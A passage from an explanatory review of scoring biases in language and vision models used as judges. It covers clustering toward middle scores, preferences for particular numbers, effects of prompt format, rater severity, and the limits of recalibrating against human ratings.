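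A one-point difference between two of Qwen's ratings corresponded to a difference of only about 0.42 points between people's ratings, so as predictions, Qwen's ratings were more than twice as spread out as they should have been. But the researchers wanted the models to stand in for participants, and a simulated group should vary as much as a real one. Qwen's standard deviation of 0.82 is too small for that.

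Shrinkage cannot explain Gemini's low average, because an ideal predictor's average equals the true average. That average stayed low when the researchers reversed the order of the words at the two ends of each scale. Three example responses somewhat improved both models' agreement with people. Step-by-step reasoning made Qwen's ratings less clustered but lowered both models' ratings further.

### Preference training as a cause

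Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn to avoid extreme scores from preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer. If people are reluctant to give extreme ratings, the model may learn to avoid them too. But the vision transformer had no such training, and its errors were towards the middle of the scale about as often as GPT-5's.

*Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests a related idea on text. It compares four small models before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and match human preferences. The models rated translations and grammatical corrections from 0 to 9, and after training their scores often clustered around 8. The researchers measured clustering by kurtosis, which is high when most scores are close to one value and a few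 are far away. For Gemma's ratings of English–German translations, kurtosis rose from 0.27 to 128.

This was an extreme case. According to their tables, kurtosis rose after training in all 12 combinations of model and collection for grammar, but in only 15 of 28 combinations of model and language pair for translation. In 24 of those 28, the scores also correlated better with human scores, so the extra clustering came with better judgement.

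A cluster of ratings at 8 out of 9 resembles GPT-5's tendency to give 4 rather than 5, but it does not explain why GPT-5 raised so many 0s to 1s. Sato and colleagues also did not separate the effects of instruction training from those of preference training. To test the hypothesis directly, researchers could have an open vision-language model score the clock drawings just before and just after preference training.

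### Favourite numbers and favourite levels

A judge model may often answer 8 because it rates most translations as good, or because it favours the number itself. Changing the numbers on the scale helps to distinguish these two causes. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had text models rate summaries on five-point scales that started at different numbers. The two smaller Qwen2.5 models favoured 2 both on a scale from 0 to 4, where it is the middle score, and on a scale from 2 to 6, where it is the worst. If they had favoured the middle score, they would have favoured 4 on the second scale. This bias also seems to affect how the models rank the summaries. Qwen2.5-14B's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.468 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 0.313 on the scale from 2 to 6.

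Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, used stranger scales to test GPT-5-mini on 2,284 answers to questions and instructions. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the top score 79 per cent of the time. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which it gave 58.5 per cent of the time. After conversion to a scale from 0 to 100, a 7.0 is worth only 80:

(7.0 − 6.2) ÷ (7.2 − 6.2) × 100 = 80

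This scale, which nobody would choose in practice, exposes a preference for round numbers that ordinary scales hide because their top score is round. When Kim and colleagues replaced the 0–5 scale with a 0–10 or 0–100 scale, average scores changed by at most 4.1 points out of 100. The preference also appears within ordinary scales. In *CBEval* (2024), models that graded student essays favoured multiples of 5, and 65 out of 100 most of all.

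A clearer prompt helped on some tasks. Kim and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent answer. On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of mathematics answers whose converted score differed from their score on the ordinary scale by more than 10 points fell from 64.8 to 3.2 per cent. For open-ended requests, the share fell only from 97.1 to 71.6 per cent.

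Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept five levels and changed only how the prompt presented them. For two of their five judges, the table compares the results on 2,780 text answers with those from a prompt that listed the levels from 1 to 5.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o: scores changed | GPT-4o: mean absolute shift | Qwen3-8B: scores changed | Qwen3-8B: mean absolute shift |
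|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 0.29 | 46.2% | 0.53 |
| Levels listed in random order | 22.6% | 0.27 | 34.9% | 0.40 |
| Letters instead of numbers | 18.2% | 0.21 | 30.5% | 0.35 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.19 | 33.0% | 0.38 |
| Example answer worth 5 added | 45.5% | 0.56 | 36.5% | 0.44 |

These figures are upper limits on the effects, because the study reports no noise floor. The judges ran at temperature zero but wrote feedback before each score, so their answers could still diverge between runs. The example answer also shows the judge what a 5 looks like, and it improved GPT-4o's agreement with human scores, so a shift it caused is not necessarily a bias. Examples scored 1 to 4 were more troubling, because DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 judges tended to give scores close to the example's.

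Each judge also had favourite scores. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5, while GPT-4o and Mistral-Small favoured 4. Replacing the digits with letters or Roman numerals did not fundamentally change these distributions, except perhaps for Qwen3-8B. If GPT-4o favours a B as much as a 4, it favours the second-best level and not the digit, so correcting for a favourite digit would not help with this habit.

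### Measuring a preference for numbers

*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measures which numbers a model favours by asking it for a random one. None of the five small text models tested picked every number equally often. Llama-3.1-8B favoured the highest number on the scale, Gemma-2-9B favoured both ends, and Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B tended to pick 1. These preferences changed with the range of the scale and with the task described before the request, so one measurement doesn't apply to every prompt.

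Their correction lowers the probability of numbers that the model favours:

new weight = original probability × (even share ÷ probability as a random number)^λ

The weights then need rescaling to add up to 1. On a five-point scale, the even share is 0.2, so if the model picks 4 as its random number with a probability of 0.4, the correction halves the weight of 4 when λ is 1. The researchers used human scores to help choose λ, so the method still relies partly on human labels.

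The version that included the task description cut the mean squared error, averaged over the five models, from 2.15 to 1.02 for the coherence of summaries, but only from 1.75 to 1.69 for the helpfulness of chatbot replies. Four of the models gave most replies a 3 but rarely chose 3 as a random number, so the correction made 3 even more likely. The number a model most often picks at random can evidently differ from the score it overuses, and Asato and colleagues' method can correct the overuse only when the two match.

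### Severity

Psychologists call a rater's general tendency to give low scores severity. The many-facet Rasch model, which they developed for human raters, estimates it separately from the quality of the items. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the model to people and language models that rated summaries on several criteria:

ln(probability of level k + 1 ÷ probability of level k) = quality − severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold k

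Suppose a rater is equally likely to give a summary a 3 or a 4. A rater one unit more severe would give the 4 only 27 per cent of the time when choosing between those two scores. The thresholds reflect habits in using the scale. A high last threshold, for instance, means raters rarely give the top score even to good work.

Severity varies widely between models and tasks. The models that Ouaari and colleagues tested gave the same clean medical images average scores from 1.52 to 3.99 on a five-point scale. GPT-4o's ratings of the visual similarity of rocks clustered at the low end. *Rating the Raters* (2026) placed language models on a scale calibrated to human ratings of hate speech and found that all of them flagged content more readily than the median person. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), a language model was the most lenient rater,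 a machine learning model trained for the task was the strictest, and people were in between. Developers have to measure whether a model is severe or lenient, because they cannot guess it from the kind of model.

### Recalibration on human scores

To correct a rater's severity, a developer can collect human scores for a sample of images, fit an equation that predicts them from the model's scores, and apply it to all later scores:

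corrected score = c + d × model's score

If the only problem is an offset, *d* is 1 and *c* is the average human score minus the average model score. For Gemini 3 Flash's video ratings, *c* would be 3.51 − 2.66 = 0.85. Estimating an offset takes little data. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, reduced an offset of 0.71 points to within 0.08 with 100 paired scores, although the reference scores came from GPT-4, not people. A straight line cannot correct a curved distortion, however many scores are available. With 1,500 pairs, a more flexible method had smaller errors than a straight line.

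Recalibration does not make a judge better at telling good images from bad ones. In *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), 14 of 17 methods significantly reduced text judges' errors against human scores, but the median rank correlation stayed at 0.494. Similarly, GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 drawings that deserved it and 26 that deserved a 4, and no conversion of its scores could separate the two groups.

Compression is harder to correct than an offset, because reducing the errors and restoring the spread require opposite changes. The table shows four corrections to Qwen's video ratings, calculated from the published correlation and standard deviations, and each one also corrects the average.

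| Correction | d | Standard deviation of corrected ratings | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give everything the human average | 0 | 0 | 1.43 |
| Minimise the error | 0.42 | 0.34 | 1.39 |
| Correct only the average | 1 | 0.82 | 1.47 |
| Match the human spread | 1.74 | 1.43 | 1.76 |

The correction with the smallest error compresses the ratings further. Matching the human spread produces larger errors than giving every item the average rating. A developer has to choose between accurate individual scores and a realistic distribution, and only a judge whose ratings correlate more strongly with human ratings would reduce this trade-off.

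A scale's upper limit can also compress scores. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of three models scored diagnoses more strictly than a panel of experts. Recalibration removed the average difference by raising the jury's scores, but the maximum stayed at 5, so the scores fell within a narrower range.

A correction also works only while the judge's severity stays the same. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns that the usual models assume a rater is equally severe towards everyone they assess, which may be unrealistic. This assumption failed in Oamen and colleagues' study, where GPT-4o was much harsher on GPT-5.2's descriptions than on Gemma's, so applying one correction to both would not have changed the gap between them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that human raters' severity can also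 drift over time. A commercial model's severity may change with an update, and having the model re-rate a fixed set of images every few weeks would reveal this.

A correction also depends on the mix of images used to fit it. In the balanced test, many of the drawings that GPT-5 scored 1 should have scored 0, so a correction fitted there would lower its 1s. In a clinic where few drawings should score 0, the same correction would probably make its 1s too low.

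Recalibration does not remove the effect of a cue either. If a logo adds half a point to a rating and *d* is 0.42, the logo still adds 0.21 points after the correction. Differences in quality shrink by the same factor, so the logo's effect is as large relative to them as before.
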